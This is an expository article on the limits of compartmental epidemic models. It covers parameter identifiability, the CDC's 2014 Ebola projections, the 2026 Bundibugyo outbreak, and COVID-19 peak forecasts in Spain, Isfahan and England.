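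They found some use for the ambiguity, however. They started from a wrong set of parameters with the right growth rate, changed β and the latent and infectious periods at random by about 10%, and ran the model forward. The resulting epidemics varied widely. When they instead changed only the latent and infectious periods and recalculated β to keep the growth rate fixed, the epidemics stayed much closer to the true one. By their informal estimate, this works as long as the parameters are within about 20% of their true values. A forecaster can therefore get a sensible range of forecasts without knowing the parameters exactly, by ruling out combinations with the wrong growth rate.

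Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, show that swapping the latent and infectious periods, and adjusting the starting numbers to match, leaves the number of infectious people the same on every day, so even counts from a whole epidemic can't distinguish the two versions on their own. They simulated 50 days of noise-free data and ran a standard fitting program from a million starting guesses, about 80% of which led to the swapped values. In their example the swapped version needs three times as many susceptible people at the start, more than the whole population, so a modeller who knew the population and the reporting fraction could reject it. If the reporting fraction were unknown, the case counts might not rule it out.

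Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen stop fitting the two periods separately and rewrite the equations in terms of quantities that the data determine, including the sum and product of the two rates (one divided by each period). When they fitted all the parameters and starting numbers together, just under 80% of attempts converged, and about 90% did after a further refinement. The original equations seldom converged. The new version also gives the effective reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects given the immunity at that moment. It gives values for the two periods, but someone still has to determine which is which. They tested it only on noise-free data, and it does nothing about the β–γ trade-off in noisy counts from before the peak.

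In larger models, parameters that fit the same data can differ even more. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (2020), Gallo, Frasca and colleagues fitted a nine-compartment model to Italian data on home isolation, hospital patients, recoveries and deaths. Two sets of parameters fitted equally well. In one, 12% of newly infected people had no symptoms, and the number of undetected people without symptoms stayed near zero. In the other, the share was 45%, and more than 25,000 such people were infectious at the peak. The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to test people who felt well.

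### Evidence from outside the case counts

Contact tracing can distinguish between the two New York fits. Tracers ask who infected whom and how many days passed between the two infections. In the SIR model, the average gap equals the average infectious period, so the two fits imply average gaps of 2.9 and 25.6 days.

While cases are climbing, most infectious people caught the disease recently, so a tracer who works backwards from new cases finds too many short gaps between one infection and the next. In the SIR model, the average gap is then 1/β instead of 1/γ. For New York, that is 1.9 days under the three-day fit and 4.7 days under the 26-day fit, a much smaller difference than between the infectious periods themselves. In the five-day city, the tracer would find an average of 2.5 days. A forecaster who took this for the infectious period would put R0 at 1.5 instead of 2, and would expect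 58% of the city to catch the disease instead of 80%.

Antibody surveys measure how many people have had the disease, including those who never took a test. A survey after the Omicron wave could easily distinguish 59% from 99.6% if it could separate new infections from older ones, but it would come too late to help with the forecast. A survey before the wave is more useful. Bergström and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics in a population of 10,000 and sampled 1,000 people at random. When the sample measured immunity before the epidemic, their estimates of R0 averaged 1.90, the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.09. When it measured the reporting fraction at the peak, the average was 1.88 but the standard deviation was 0.27, because few people in the sample were infected at the time. Both versions also relied on a known γ and on data from the whole epidemic.

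Other health records also help. In one of the models in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025), new infections, hospital admissions and deaths together determine every parameter, even if the starting numbers are unknown. This result also assumes perfect data. For noisy data, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose a simple score for the uncertainty in an estimate, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper to the lower limit of its confidence interval. A score of 1 means a tenfold range. In their simulations, the score generally fell with longer records, and measuring additional groups sharply improved the estimates of the latent and infectious periods. New York's range of 2.9 to 25.6 days would score 0.95, although it is a range of similarly good fits, not a formal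 confidence interval.

Most forecasters borrow a value instead of collecting new evidence of this kind during an outbreak. *Coalescent Inference for Epidemics with Latent Periods* (2025) notes that most models of the effective reproduction number fix the generation time (the gap between one person's infection and the infections they cause) at a value from previous work. Gallo and colleagues prove that knowing one parameter in advance, if its value is correct, or measuring one more variable never makes the remaining parameters harder to identify and can make them easier.

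In New York, the assumed infectious period largely determines both R0 and the share of the city the model predicts will be infected. With growth of 0.175 a day, a five-day period gives an R0 of 1.9 and 76% infected, while a ten-day period gives an R0 of 2.75 and 92% infected. Both would fit the cases about as well as the curves in the table, so a good fit is no evidence that the borrowed infectious period was correct.

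Krikella, Heffernan and Jankowski (2026), in *Joint estimation of the basic reproduction number and serial interval*, tested how wrong priors affect estimates of R0 and the serial interval, the time from one person's first symptoms to those of someone they infect. They treat the serial interval as equal to the infectious period. They simulated influenza outbreaks with an R0 of 1.67 and a serial interval of five days, then estimated both from weekly case counts, using 121 different priors. The R0 estimates stayed fairly close to the true value even when the prior was wrong, but the serial interval estimates moved much more. Both were worst when the prior put R0 at 3 and the serial interval at eight days. Even with wrong priors, their R0 estimates were much less scattered than those from a standard method that uses no prior, but Karami and colleagues warn that a narrow uncertainty interval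 need not contain the true value.

A forecaster could use case counts to detect the error in a prior centred on an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of eight days, because it implies growth of 0.25 a day and the simulated outbreak grows at 0.13. A prior centred on an R0 of 2.07 and the same infectious period implies the right growth rate, so weeks of early counts would give the forecaster almost no reason to doubt it.

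## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: borrowed parameters held constant

In August 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed to know how many Ebola cases to plan for in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. The epidemic was identified in Guinea in March, and by August 31 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in West Africa, 2,914 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone.

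Forecasting this epidemic was in some ways easier than modelling New York's later Omicron wave, because nearly everyone was susceptible and earlier African outbreaks had provided estimates of Ebola's incubation and infectious periods. Yet the CDC's best-known figure was about 30 times too high, though it may not have been a forecast.

### The spreadsheet

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, describe a Microsoft Excel model called EbolaResponse. It moves people day by day through five states: susceptible, infected, incubating, infectious and recovered. This is close to an SEIR model, except that the infectious group includes people who have died but whose burial could still infect others. The model also sorts infectious patients into three categories:

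| Where the patient is | People infected per day | People infected over six days |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Home or community, with less contact and a safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Home, with no effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The modellers borrowed the incubation period, which averages 6.3 days, and the infectious period of six days, which includes the time before a traditional burial, from studies of earlier outbreaks. Earlier estimates of the infectious period were 5.6 days for a 1995 outbreak in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 3.5 days for a 2000 outbreak in Uganda. The modellers took the chance that a patient would enter hospital, and the length of the stay, from another Ugandan outbreak.

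Meltzer and colleagues could not borrow the transmission rates as easily, because earlier outbreaks gave very different values. For patients at home with no isolation, the estimate was 1.8 new infections per patient from the Congolese outbreak and 0.1 from the Ugandan one. They instead fitted three sets of numbers to the cases reported up to August 28 or 29: the daily risks in the table, the share of patients in each category, and the number of infected people arriving from elsewhere. They adjusted these until the model's running total matched the reported one, judging the match by eye. For August 28 the model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia, against 1,550 reported. With so many adjustable numbers, other combinations would probably have matched about as well, as in New York.

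In late August, 10% of Liberian patients in the model were in hospital, 8% were in safer care at home and 82% had no isolation. The average patient therefore infected

0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5 people

With about ten days between one infection and the next, cases double every 16 or 17 days, within the range of 15 to 20 days that Meltzer and colleagues report for Liberia.

The spreadsheet multiplies each day's new infections by the share of people still susceptible, as the SIR equations do. But Ebola had infected fewer than one person in a thousand, so this factor stayed close to 1. Meltzer and colleagues say it lowers the estimates appreciably only after 40–50% of the population has caught the disease. Until then, the model effectively produces exponential growth, with no peak for a very long time unless someone changes its inputs.

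### Estimating the missing cases from hospital beds

To estimate how many cases were going unreported, Meltzer and colleagues compared two estimates of the hospital beds in use in Liberia on August 28. Their model, fitted to reported cases, implied 143, while experts who knew the working treatment units put the number at 320. The ratio is 2.2, but the modellers settled on a correction factor of 2.5, which raised Liberia's count from 1,552 cases to 3,915. After they refitted the model to the corrected cases, it implied 367 beds, somewhat more than the experts' figure.

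The under-reporting factor depends on the borrowed hospital stays, which ranged from 4 to 12 days, and on expert opinion. It could also be too low. If full units were turning patients away, as Meltzer and colleagues thought possible, the number of occupied beds reflected the units' capacity rather than the number of people who were ill. They also applied the Liberian factor to Sierra Leone, and warned that under-reporting could vary by region and change over time.

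### 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million

The model projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by September 30, or 21,000 after correction. Without additional interventions or changes in people's behaviour, it projected 550,000 by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after correction.

Those 112 days allow about six doublings, so small differences in the growth rate have a large effect on the forecast. Starting from 8,000 cases, a doubling time of 15 days gives 1.4 million reported cases by January 20, 20 days gives 390,000, and 30 days gives 106,000. Meltzer and colleagues gave doubling times of 15–20 days for Liberia and 30–40 days for Sierra Leone.

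They also modelled what would happen if more patients were isolated. In one scenario, the share of Liberian patients in treatment units or safer care at home rose from 18% in August to 70% by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by January 20. In a second set of scenarios, the share in treatment units alone rose from 10% to 70% over 90 days. Only the starting date differed:

| Start of the increase | New cases per day at the highest point | After correction |
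|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 1,335 | 3,408 |
| October 23 | 4,178 | 10,646 |
| November 22 | 10,184 (still rising on January 20) | 25,847 |

Each month of delay made the highest point two and a half to three times as high.

With the values in the first table, the average patient infects fewer than one person once just under half of patients are isolated, so the 70% target is well above the level at which the modeled epidemic starts to shrink. At 70%, the average patient infects about 0.65 people, and the epidemic shrinks nearly as fast as it had grown.

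### Failed forecast or scenario projection

The blog emptywheel (2015) put the number of cases at 21,000 as of January 11, including Guinea, which the CDC's projection left out. Without Guinea, WHO's count was about 18,500, a thirtieth of the projected 550,000. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, came to 28,616 cases, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). By November 2014, *Nature* was reporting that models had overestimated the epidemic.

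In the 2016 review *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and other CDC modellers defend their work. They call the early estimates a worst-case scenario and say that the international response prevented it. They also credit the estimates, among other factors, with persuading officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015 ten countries had provided about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States.

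The conditions on the estimate were public from the start. The September announcement, as carried by Infection Control Today, said the numbers "do not reflect current conditions" because they left out the relief effort. The paper said the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as help arrived. Sheridan (2014), *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, put the largest number in the headline and "worst-case scenario" in the first sentence.

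The 550,000 figure was a scenario projection whose conditions did not hold, so the outcome can neither refute nor confirm it. This defence also leaves some of the error unexplained. WHO had counted 6,000 cases in the two countries by September 28, while the model had projected 8,000 by September 30. In the WHO figures that modellers at the University of Michigan used soon afterwards, Liberia's new cases reached about 410 in the week ending September 14, then fell to 301 and 240 in the next two weeks. Late reports may explain part of that fall. But if the fall was real, it began before the CDC published its projection, and aid that governments had only just promised can hardly have caused it. People were probably already avoiding the sick and changing how they buried the dead, which the projection assumed would not happen.

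The modellers also suggested limiting projections to something like three months, but January 20 was almost five months after their data ended. They had checked the model against reported cases 11 and 16 days after their last data, and its estimates were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone.

The isolation scenarios are easier to test, because many patients really were isolated. Meltzer and colleagues estimate that between September 23 and October 31 about 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% in community centres or similar care, with safe burials. With those shares, the values in the first table give

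0.20 × 0.12 + 0.35 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 1.8 ≈ 0.9 infections per patient

which implies a slow decline, and Liberia's cases did decline. This is real evidence for the model, although the 35% covers care outside hospitals that is hard to count. The review also says that the measures together prevented 9,097 cases, but that figure depends on what would have happened without them, which is the point in dispute.

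Claims that the predictions were accurate go too far for Sierra Leone. The review quotes praise that they "closely matched the actual case trajectory after effective intervention", and emptywheel argued in January 2015 that the modelling had been accurate. But *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that incidence there rose steeply from August to November and fell in many areas only in December, when more beds opened. West Africa had nearly 7,000 more cases after the date by which the first scenario had the epidemic almost finished. The other scenarios were too high. At 1,335 cases a day, two weeks would have produced as many cases as the two countries had reported in the whole epidemic by mid-January.

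Other modellers made similar errors. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* used data from the same two countries and forecast a worsening epidemic with no peak by December 31, but Liberia's epidemic had peaked by then.

The CDC's figure of 550,000 would have led an official to the right decision in September about whether to send help. But readers could also easily have used it to decide how many beds to build for January, and they would have built far too many.

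### Fitting a model to a running total

Another weakness of EbolaResponse, and of many other Ebola models in 2014, was that it was fitted to cumulative cases. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2014) shows why this makes a forecast look more certain than it is.

Suppose that a country has 100 new cases a week but reports 120, 90 and 110, with errors of +20, −10 and +10. The running totals are then 120, 210 and 320 instead of 100, 200 and 300, with errors of +20, +10 and +20. The first week's mistake remains in every later total. Standard fitting methods assume that each data point's error is independent, so they treat one mistake repeated for months as months of separate evidence. A running total also rises smoothly even when the weekly counts are erratic, and a smooth curve is easy to fit closely.

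A deterministic model adds to the false confidence. It leaves out the role of chance in who infects whom, so the same inputs always produce the same epidemic, and modelers have to treat any gap between the model and the data as reporting error. A stochastic model includes chance, so its results vary from run to run.

King and colleagues used a stochastic SEIR model to simulate 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise. Each outbreak lasted 39 weeks, with an R0 of 1.4 and one case in five reported. They then fitted a deterministic model to the weekly counts and again to the running totals. The R0 estimates were fairly accurate on average either way, because both kinds of data grow at a rate that depends on R0. But the fits to running totals seriously underestimated the reporting noise, so their 99% confidence intervals for R0 contained the true value only about 25% of the time.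 Ma's fits to running totals, described earlier, had a similar fault. King and colleagues had given the fitting procedure the correct incubation and infectious periods, which real forecasters don't have.

They then fitted the models to WHO's reports from West Africa. For Sierra Leone, they estimated from the weekly counts that reports varied by about 20% around their expected value, beyond the ordinary randomness of counting. From the running totals, they estimated about 3%. For Liberia, the stochastic model fitted to weekly counts gave an R0 of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 2.2. The deterministic model fitted to running totals gave 2.0, with a range of 1.9 to 2.1.

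The seemingly small difference between these ranges matters because growth compounds. With the incubation and infectious periods that King and colleagues used, ten weeks of growth multiplies cases by 9 when R0 is 1.7 and by 28 when it is 2.2. The narrower range gives multiples of 14 to 23. The stochastic model's forecasts also spread out further over time because chance events in transmission build on one another.

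The stochastic model also helped to show where the SEIR equations failed. In simulations of the fitted model, cases varied more from week to week than in the real data for Guinea, Liberia and the region as a whole. The Sierra Leone model passed this check but did less well on stricter ones. King and colleagues suggest that the equations failed because they assume everyone in a country mixes evenly, while Ebola flared up in one district and then another. A modeller who looked only at the running total of cases would have missed the problem, because the total smooths out weekly variation.

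Even with good statistical practice, the reporting fraction could not be estimated from the counts. King and colleagues' model fitted the data from Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone equally well at every value they tried, so they fixed the fraction at 20%. The CDC's underreporting factor of 2.5 corresponds to a reporting fraction of 40%.

Their other fixed values came from WHO's study of the 2014 epidemic, which gave an average incubation period of 11.4 days and an infectious period of 7 days, compared with the CDC's 6.3 and 6. Using WHO's values would have changed the CDC's forecast of 550,000 cases very little, because the CDC fitted the growth rate to the case reports, and an extrapolation depends on that rate alone. The difference matters more for the share of patients who must be isolated. With WHO's longer periods, the same growth rate implies about 2.0 infections per patient instead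 of 1.5. If the CDC's transmission values are scaled up to match, close to 65% of patients would have to be isolated before cases started to fall, instead of just under half. The CDC's 70% target would still have worked, but by a small margin.

### Forecasting invented outbreaks

Nobody can observe how the West African epidemic would have developed without aid. The Ebola Forecasting Challenge avoided this problem by using synthetic outbreaks, which its organisers generated with a detailed computer model based on the epidemic in Liberia. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The challenge compared eight modelling approaches on four outbreaks, which differed in the strength of the interventions and the quality of the data. At five points in each outbreak, the teams forecast the next four weeks of cases, the peak and the final size.

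A weighted average of all eight models predicted weekly cases better than any single model. More complex models were no more accurate than simple ones. The best short-term forecasts came from models with few parameters, fitted only to the most recent part of the outbreak. Such models can adjust when transmission changes. EbolaResponse let its patient shares change every 30 days when it was fitted to past data, but its main projection held them constant for almost five months.

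By the second forecasting point, just before the peak, estimates of the final size were within 20% of the true value. But all the teams did badly on the fourth outbreak, which was uncontrolled, had very noisy reports, and most resembled Liberia in August 2014.

### The 2026 outbreak

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. Modellers published projections within weeks, but the prominent projections of case numbers did not come from compartmental models. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), a June review by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, describes only the agency's own model as compartmental.

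That model has six groups, with separate infectious groups for people who will recover and people who will die. ECDC's *Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA* (2026) used it to estimate how many people would be carrying the virus between June 11 and 25 if current trends continued, and from that estimated the risk to Europe at about one infected person per 24,000 travellers. The modellers said they wanted approximate ranges, not an accurate prediction of the epidemic. The model's earlier figures for deaths agreed with the suspected deaths reported in late May, but it did not produce a longer-range forecast of cases that anyone could score.

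The CDC's new projection came from a branching process, which starts with one infected person and randomly generates the people each case infects. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated 500 outbreaks for each scenario and projected cases 90 days ahead, to August 22. If 20% of patients were isolated, 85% of the simulations reached 10,000 cases and 65% reached 20,000. If 70% were isolated, 94% stayed below 10,000. These figures assume 50 deaths by May 24, and the modellers also ran the scenarios with 100 and 200. The ranges and the shorter horizon are clear improvements on 2014.

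But the modellers again borrowed an important value. Their median R0 was 2.51 after they calibrated the model to the death count, almost the same as they had initially assumed. ECDC pointed out that the projection might be too high, because an earlier outbreak of the same virus had an estimated R0 of 1.37. Mooring and colleagues also acknowledged that they had left out changes in behaviour.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,794 confirmed cases by August 26. In June, the CDC official in charge of the response told reporters that isolation seemed to be at the lower end, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). The 20% scenario is therefore the natural comparison, and only 15% of its simulations ended below 10,000 cases. However, the projection counted all cases, while WHO counted only confirmed ones. One estimate that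 ECDC cites put infections in mid-June at 3 to 10 times the reported number. If that range still applied in August, there had been about 17,000 to 58,000 infections. The reporting fraction is too uncertain to show whether the projection was too high.

Some other projections were clearly too low. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* fitted growth curves, statistical models with no transmission mechanism, to reports up to July 14. Its scenarios ranged from about 2,400 to 10,800 confirmed cases by January 14, 2027, but the count had reached 11,613 by November 19 and was still rising, according to Davis's *Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks* (2026).

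From late August to mid-November, the country confirmed a fairly steady 450 to 500 new cases a week. WHO reported in October that the epidemic was slowing in some areas and growing in others. An SEIR model with constant parameters cannot easily reproduce this plateau. The two worst-affected provinces have more than 13 million people, nearly all still susceptible, so cases in the model would either keep growing exponentially or die away. To hold them level for three months, a modeller would have to set the average number of infections per patient very close to 1, and in May nobody had a reason to choose that value.

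## COVID-19 peaks in Spain, Isfahan and England

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals needed to know when each wave would peak and how many patients would arrive at once. Peak forecasts often failed for two reasons. The transmission rate, β, changes during a wave because governments impose restrictions and people change their habits. Even if β stays constant, the counts fit a modest peak about as well as an enormous one until the wave is close to its peak, partly because of the β–γ trade-off seen in New York's Omicron wave.

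### A second wave in Isfahan

Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues (2021), in *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic*, fitted an SIR model to hospital admissions and deaths from February 14 to April 11, 2020 in the Iranian province of Isfahan, an area of about 4.6 million people. They assumed that 21% of infected people went to hospital, since about 70% develop symptoms and 30% of those become severely ill. No single R0 fitted the eight weeks well, so they used four, each covering about two weeks. The highest was 1.0165, at the start, and the lowest was 1.0040, in the second half of March.

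The forecast had three scenarios. In the good one, people kept strictly apart. In the feasible one, schools and universities stayed closed and the authorities limited gatherings. In the bad one, people went back to ordinary life, and R0 returned to its February value.

| Scenario | R0 from April 28 | Hospital admissions | Deaths | Epidemic over by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0050 | 12,969 | 803 | June 10 |
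| Feasible | 1.0095 | 14,902 | 922 | July 18 |
| Bad | 1.0165 | 22,175 | 1,373 | August 15 |

The feasible scenario matched daily admissions until mid-June, two months after the data ended. In early July a larger and longer wave began, which none of the scenarios included. By October 22 the province had 43,293 cases, counted by hospital admissions, about twice the total in the bad scenario.

Moein and colleagues suggest several reasons, including ceremonies and gatherings, travel into the province and waning immunity. Changes in behaviour surely mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the bad scenario already included a return to ordinary life and the modellers still thought a second peak unlikely. The trouble was the R0 they used for ordinary life, 1.0165, at which infections start to fall once 1.6% of the population has caught the virus. The modellers who simulated New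 York before its lockdown used an R0 of 3, at which infections keep rising until two-thirds of people have caught it.

An R0 this close to 1 should have been a warning, because cases could then double once a week only if the average infectious period were about four hours. The Bombay plague curve gave a similarly absurd answer when the whole census population was counted as susceptible. People in Isfahan probably ended much of the spring wave by staying apart, but in the model with these values, the decline comes largely from a shortage of susceptible people, even though about 98% of the province is still susceptible.

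Other SIR models missed later waves too. Moein and colleagues cite one that predicted 330,000 infections in India at the end of September 2020, when the actual figure was around 900,000. Another predicted that Italy's epidemic would end in August with 182,051 cases, but a second wave in October took the total above 700,000.

### Spain's lockdown

Spain's government closed schools and universities on March 11, 2020 and ordered a strict lockdown on March 14. The date of the change in β was therefore public, but nobody knew how much effect the measures would have.

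Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a group to the SIR model for susceptible people in confinement. Susceptible people go into confinement at a daily rate q and come out at a daily rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. While few people have caught the virus, the share of people outside confinement t days after the lockdown starts is

(p + q e^(−(p+q)t)) / (p + q)

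The number of infectious people grows at a daily rate of β times this share, minus γ. The share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q), so the lockdown eventually makes infections decline only if

R0 × p/(p + q) < 1

If the left-hand side is above 1, growth slows and then settles at a lower exponential rate until susceptible people become scarce. Growth also slows if the left-hand side is below 1, so a slowdown in Spain was not enough to tell whether a peak was coming.

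The middle values of Castro and colleagues' estimates for Spain were β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day. These give an R0 of 20, which is not believable for the virus. The value of γ comes from official records of recoveries and deaths, and implies that a case stayed active for 48 days on average. Castro and colleagues warn that fitted values like these may not match direct measurements. With these values, about 10% of people are outside confinement in the long run, and R0 × p/(p + q) is about 2. The doubling time of cases rises from 1.7 days to 31 days, so the lockdown slows the epidemic without stopping it.

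If p were 0.002 instead of 0.007, there would be only 7% fewer active cases on day 18 of the lockdown (March 29, counting from the school closures), and they would be growing by about 12% a day instead of 13%. Ordinary reporting delays could hide a difference that small. But with p = 0.002 the wave peaks on day 62, in mid-May, when p = 0.007 gives 2.7 times as many active cases and the number is still rising.

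Castro and colleagues fitted the model to active cases up to March 29. The lockdown produced a peak in 26% of the fitted parameter combinations and only slowed the epidemic in the other 74%. These figures applied to the lockdown as it stood before March 30, when the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The actual peak around April 18 therefore does not show that the 26% was wrong.

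Data from after the peak improved the forecasts less than one might expect. With data up to April 18, the most likely forecast drifted away from the real counts after about two weeks. Even with three more weeks of data, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

They also generated error-free data from the model, using the middle values above, and fitted only the growing phase. The possible trajectories still varied widely, and in 3% of them the lockdown worked, although it did not work in the model that generated the data. Castro and colleagues conclude that epidemics, like the weather, are intrinsically unpredictable beyond a short horizon. This slightly overstates the result, because their fitting procedure allowed for errors in the data even when there were none, as a procedure for real counts must. The experiment therefore measures how little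 a forecaster can learn before the peak, rather than whether the epidemic itself is unpredictable, though the difference would not have mattered to a hospital manager in March 2020.

### People respond to the epidemic, and to the forecast

Much of the change in the transmission rate β can't be tied to a date, as a lockdown can. People see fewer friends and wear masks when deaths rise, so β falls and the wave slows. They relax once deaths fall, and β rises again. More data can improve the estimate of β so far, but it can't give a single value for the rest of the wave, because β will keep changing.

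Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, tested how much this matters on COVID-19 deaths in 20 US locations from March to July 2020. In one version of their model β was constant. In the others it fell as daily deaths rose, for example as

β = β₀ e^(−ζ × daily deaths)

where ζ measures how strongly people react. The version that combined two such formulas fitted better in 18 of the 20 locations, all but Iowa and New York. It also gave a higher R0 everywhere, by a median of 1.26, and a lower share of people infected by the end, by a median of 3 percentage points.

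A constant β makes the virus look less contagious and the epidemic larger. The same value must fit both the fast early growth and the months when people were being careful, so the estimate falls somewhere in between. A wave in the model can also end only when enough people have been infected, so reproducing the decline takes more infections. When Pant and colleagues generated artificial deaths from a model with a behavioural response, the constant-β model erred in the same two ways. For the real locations, the gaps are between two models' estimates, and they are errors only if people reacted to deaths roughly as the formula assumes.

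People's response to deaths can also change the shape of a wave. According to *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, deaths can stay nearly level for long periods while most people are still susceptible, so the danger may not fall quickly after a peak. Weekly case counts in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in Congo had a similar plateau, though the plateau alone can't show its cause. The paper also reports that in most US states people started moving around more before deaths had peaked. Awareness of deaths alone would not produce that, but fatigue with restrictions could.

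Forecasters also learn late that β has changed. In *The Quixotic Task of Forecasting Peaks of COVID-19*, Reis, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) fitted a model with a separate compartment for deaths, and a β that could change once, to data from Austria, Germany, Italy and South Korea. Away from the peaks, its forecasts were accurate for 20 to 30 days. With data ending ten or five days before a peak, it overestimated active cases in every country and missed the peak by more than a month. To recover the true course of β, they needed data from ten days after the peak for Austria and fifteen days after it for Italy. An infected person takes days to develop symptoms and more days to get a test result, so the counts on the day before a peak mostly reflect how people behaved a week or two earlier.

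People can also respond to the forecast itself. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, add behavioral responses to an SIR model with an R0 of 10. Without any response, 67% of the population is infectious at the peak. In one version, people cut their contacts according to how many are infectious now, and a quick response lowers the peak by about 8%. In another, they respond to the forecast peak, which the model recalculates as contacts change, and a quick response lowers the peak by about 12%. Contacts then settle at around 72% of normal, the level at which the forecast peak is 59% and a forecast of 59% keeps contacts unchanged. The original forecast of 67% was correct for normal contacts, but it turns out too high because people respond to it.

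The size of these effects depends on the formula for how people react, and Record and Pershing chose theirs for simplicity. The asymmetry they found probably holds for other formulas too. A forecast that is too high makes people more careful and lowers the real peak, while one that is too low raises it. Forecasters therefore face an awkward ethical question about whether to exaggerate.

Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined 246 sets of forecasts that a University of Texas group made for the Austin area between August 2020 and April 2022. The group's model used mobile phone data to track social distancing, but it still tended to forecast too many hospital and intensive care patients, especially 15 to 20 days ahead and while admissions were rising. The bias was weaker for deaths. Sudhakar and colleagues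 blame the SIR framework, but they also say that the forecasts shaped Austin's staged restrictions. If the restrictions worked, some of the forecasts were too high because officials acted on them, and comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot separate that effect from a fault in the equations.

One remedy is to model the behaviour, as Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) do in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*. They multiply β by the share of people who are not keeping their distance, and let that share change with the incentives for distancing. They estimate four numbers describing these incentives from hospital data and take the disease parameters from the literature. In rolling monthly forecasts for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona during the first year of the pandemic, their model was more accurate over short and medium horizons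 than an SEIR model in which β varied only with the season.

The new parameters bring back the identifiability problem. In two of the six simulated epidemics that Hong and colleagues used as tests, the model followed infections closely, but its estimates of the incentives were far off. In two others the estimates were nearly right, but small errors made the typical forecast miss later peaks. Few modellers check such forecasts. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. In that review, 68% of the studies fitted their models to real data, but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

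### A simulated wave with a constant β

To see what a forecaster could do if people never changed their behaviour, Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, began with simulated epidemics before turning to England's Omicron wave. They rewrite the SIR formula for peak prevalence so that it uses the early growth rate r:

peak prevalence = S₀ × (rD − ln(1 + rD)) / (1 + rD)

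Here S₀ is the share of people susceptible at the start and D is the average infectious period. With growth of 0.2 a day, an infectious period of seven days and half the population susceptible, 11% of people are infectious at the peak. This rises to 22% if everyone is susceptible, and falls to 5% if half are susceptible but the infectious period is three and a half days. To forecast hospital admissions, the modeller must also know what share of infected people need a hospital bed, because the peak in admissions is proportional to that share too.

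The simulations used the first set of values, with 10% of infected people going to hospital, in populations of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. The daily numbers of infections, recoveries and hospital admissions were random. Keeling and Dyson lined the epidemics up so that admissions peaked on day 50, at about 153 a day per 100,000 people. They then fitted an SIR model to the admissions up to a given day and projected it forward, repeating this for a hundred simulated epidemics at each population size.

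In the population of 100,000, forecasts from the first two weeks were generally too low, because admissions were so few and irregular that the fit often seriously underestimated the growth rate. Once the epidemic was growing exponentially, forecasts were generally too high, and they became accurate only close to the peak. In the larger populations, forecasts became useful sooner, but those made early on were still substantially too high. In a detailed run with a million people, the fit could determine only one parameter, the growth rate, by day 40, ten days before the peak.

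Keeling and Dyson trace the overestimates largely to their prior for the share of infected people who go to hospital, which averaged about 41% when the true figure was 10%, so the switch from too low to too high is not a general rule. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value and drew everything else from the priors, the median forecast peak was 233% of the true one. With a hospitalisation prior that averaged 10%, it was 48%. Until growth starts to slow, the forecast peak therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's prior assumptions. The true peak usually lay within the 95% range, but that range is very wide at this stage.

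Chance in who infects whom adds some uncertainty even for a forecaster who knows every parameter. Rojas-Venegas, Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*, calculated the probability of every possible course of an SIR epidemic and found that the uncertainty is greatest around the peak. Computer memory limited the calculation to 100 people. In a country with thousands of infections, chance matters much less, and the larger simulations for England suggest that unknown parameters are the bigger obstacle.

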